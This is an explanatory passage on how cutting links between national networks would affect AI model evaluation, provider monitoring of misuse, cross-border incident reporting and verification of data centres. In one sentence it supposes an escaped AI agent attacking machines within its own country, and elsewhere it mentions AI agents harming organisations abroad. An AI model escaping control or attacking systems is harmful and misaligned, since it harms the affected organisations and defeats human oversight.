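If governments cut the links between their national networks, an evaluator in one country could lose access to models hosted in another. No published case appears to document this, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how evaluators and security teams work now.

Open-weight models would be the easiest to keep evaluating. A traveller could carry one across a border on a drive, and foreign institutes could then copy it as needed. Closed models would be harder, because evaluators would have to travel to the developer or trust results from the developer's country. During a dispute between the two countries, the developer's government might refuse them visas, or their own government might doubt the results.

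Companies would also see less of how people abroad use AI. Users who could no longer reach a foreign provider would turn to domestic services or local copies of open-weight models. A domestic provider could still monitor its customers, but it might report misuse only to its own government. An attacker banned by one provider could switch to a provider in another country that didn't know about the ban.

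Incident reports are short, so national teams could still exchange them by phone or through embassies, but fewer people would be able to discover the incidents. Border filters like Russia's could keep foreign researchers from noticing an AI-driven attack until it spread. The Commission's question about European victims shows why this matters. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but their agents could have harmed organisations anywhere.

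Restricted links might also stop some of that harm from crossing a border. An escaped agent could reach fewer foreign machines, though it could still attack those in its own country.

Isolation would have less effect on proposals for verifying chip use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists satellite images, infrared images and suppliers' documents among the ways to find hidden data centres. None of these requires a network connection to the suspected country. Inspectors would still need permission to enter the buildings.

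That permission depends on political relations, which may also matter more than network links for sharing information about AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues. The published list includes China, despite its Great Firewall, but not Russia or Iran.
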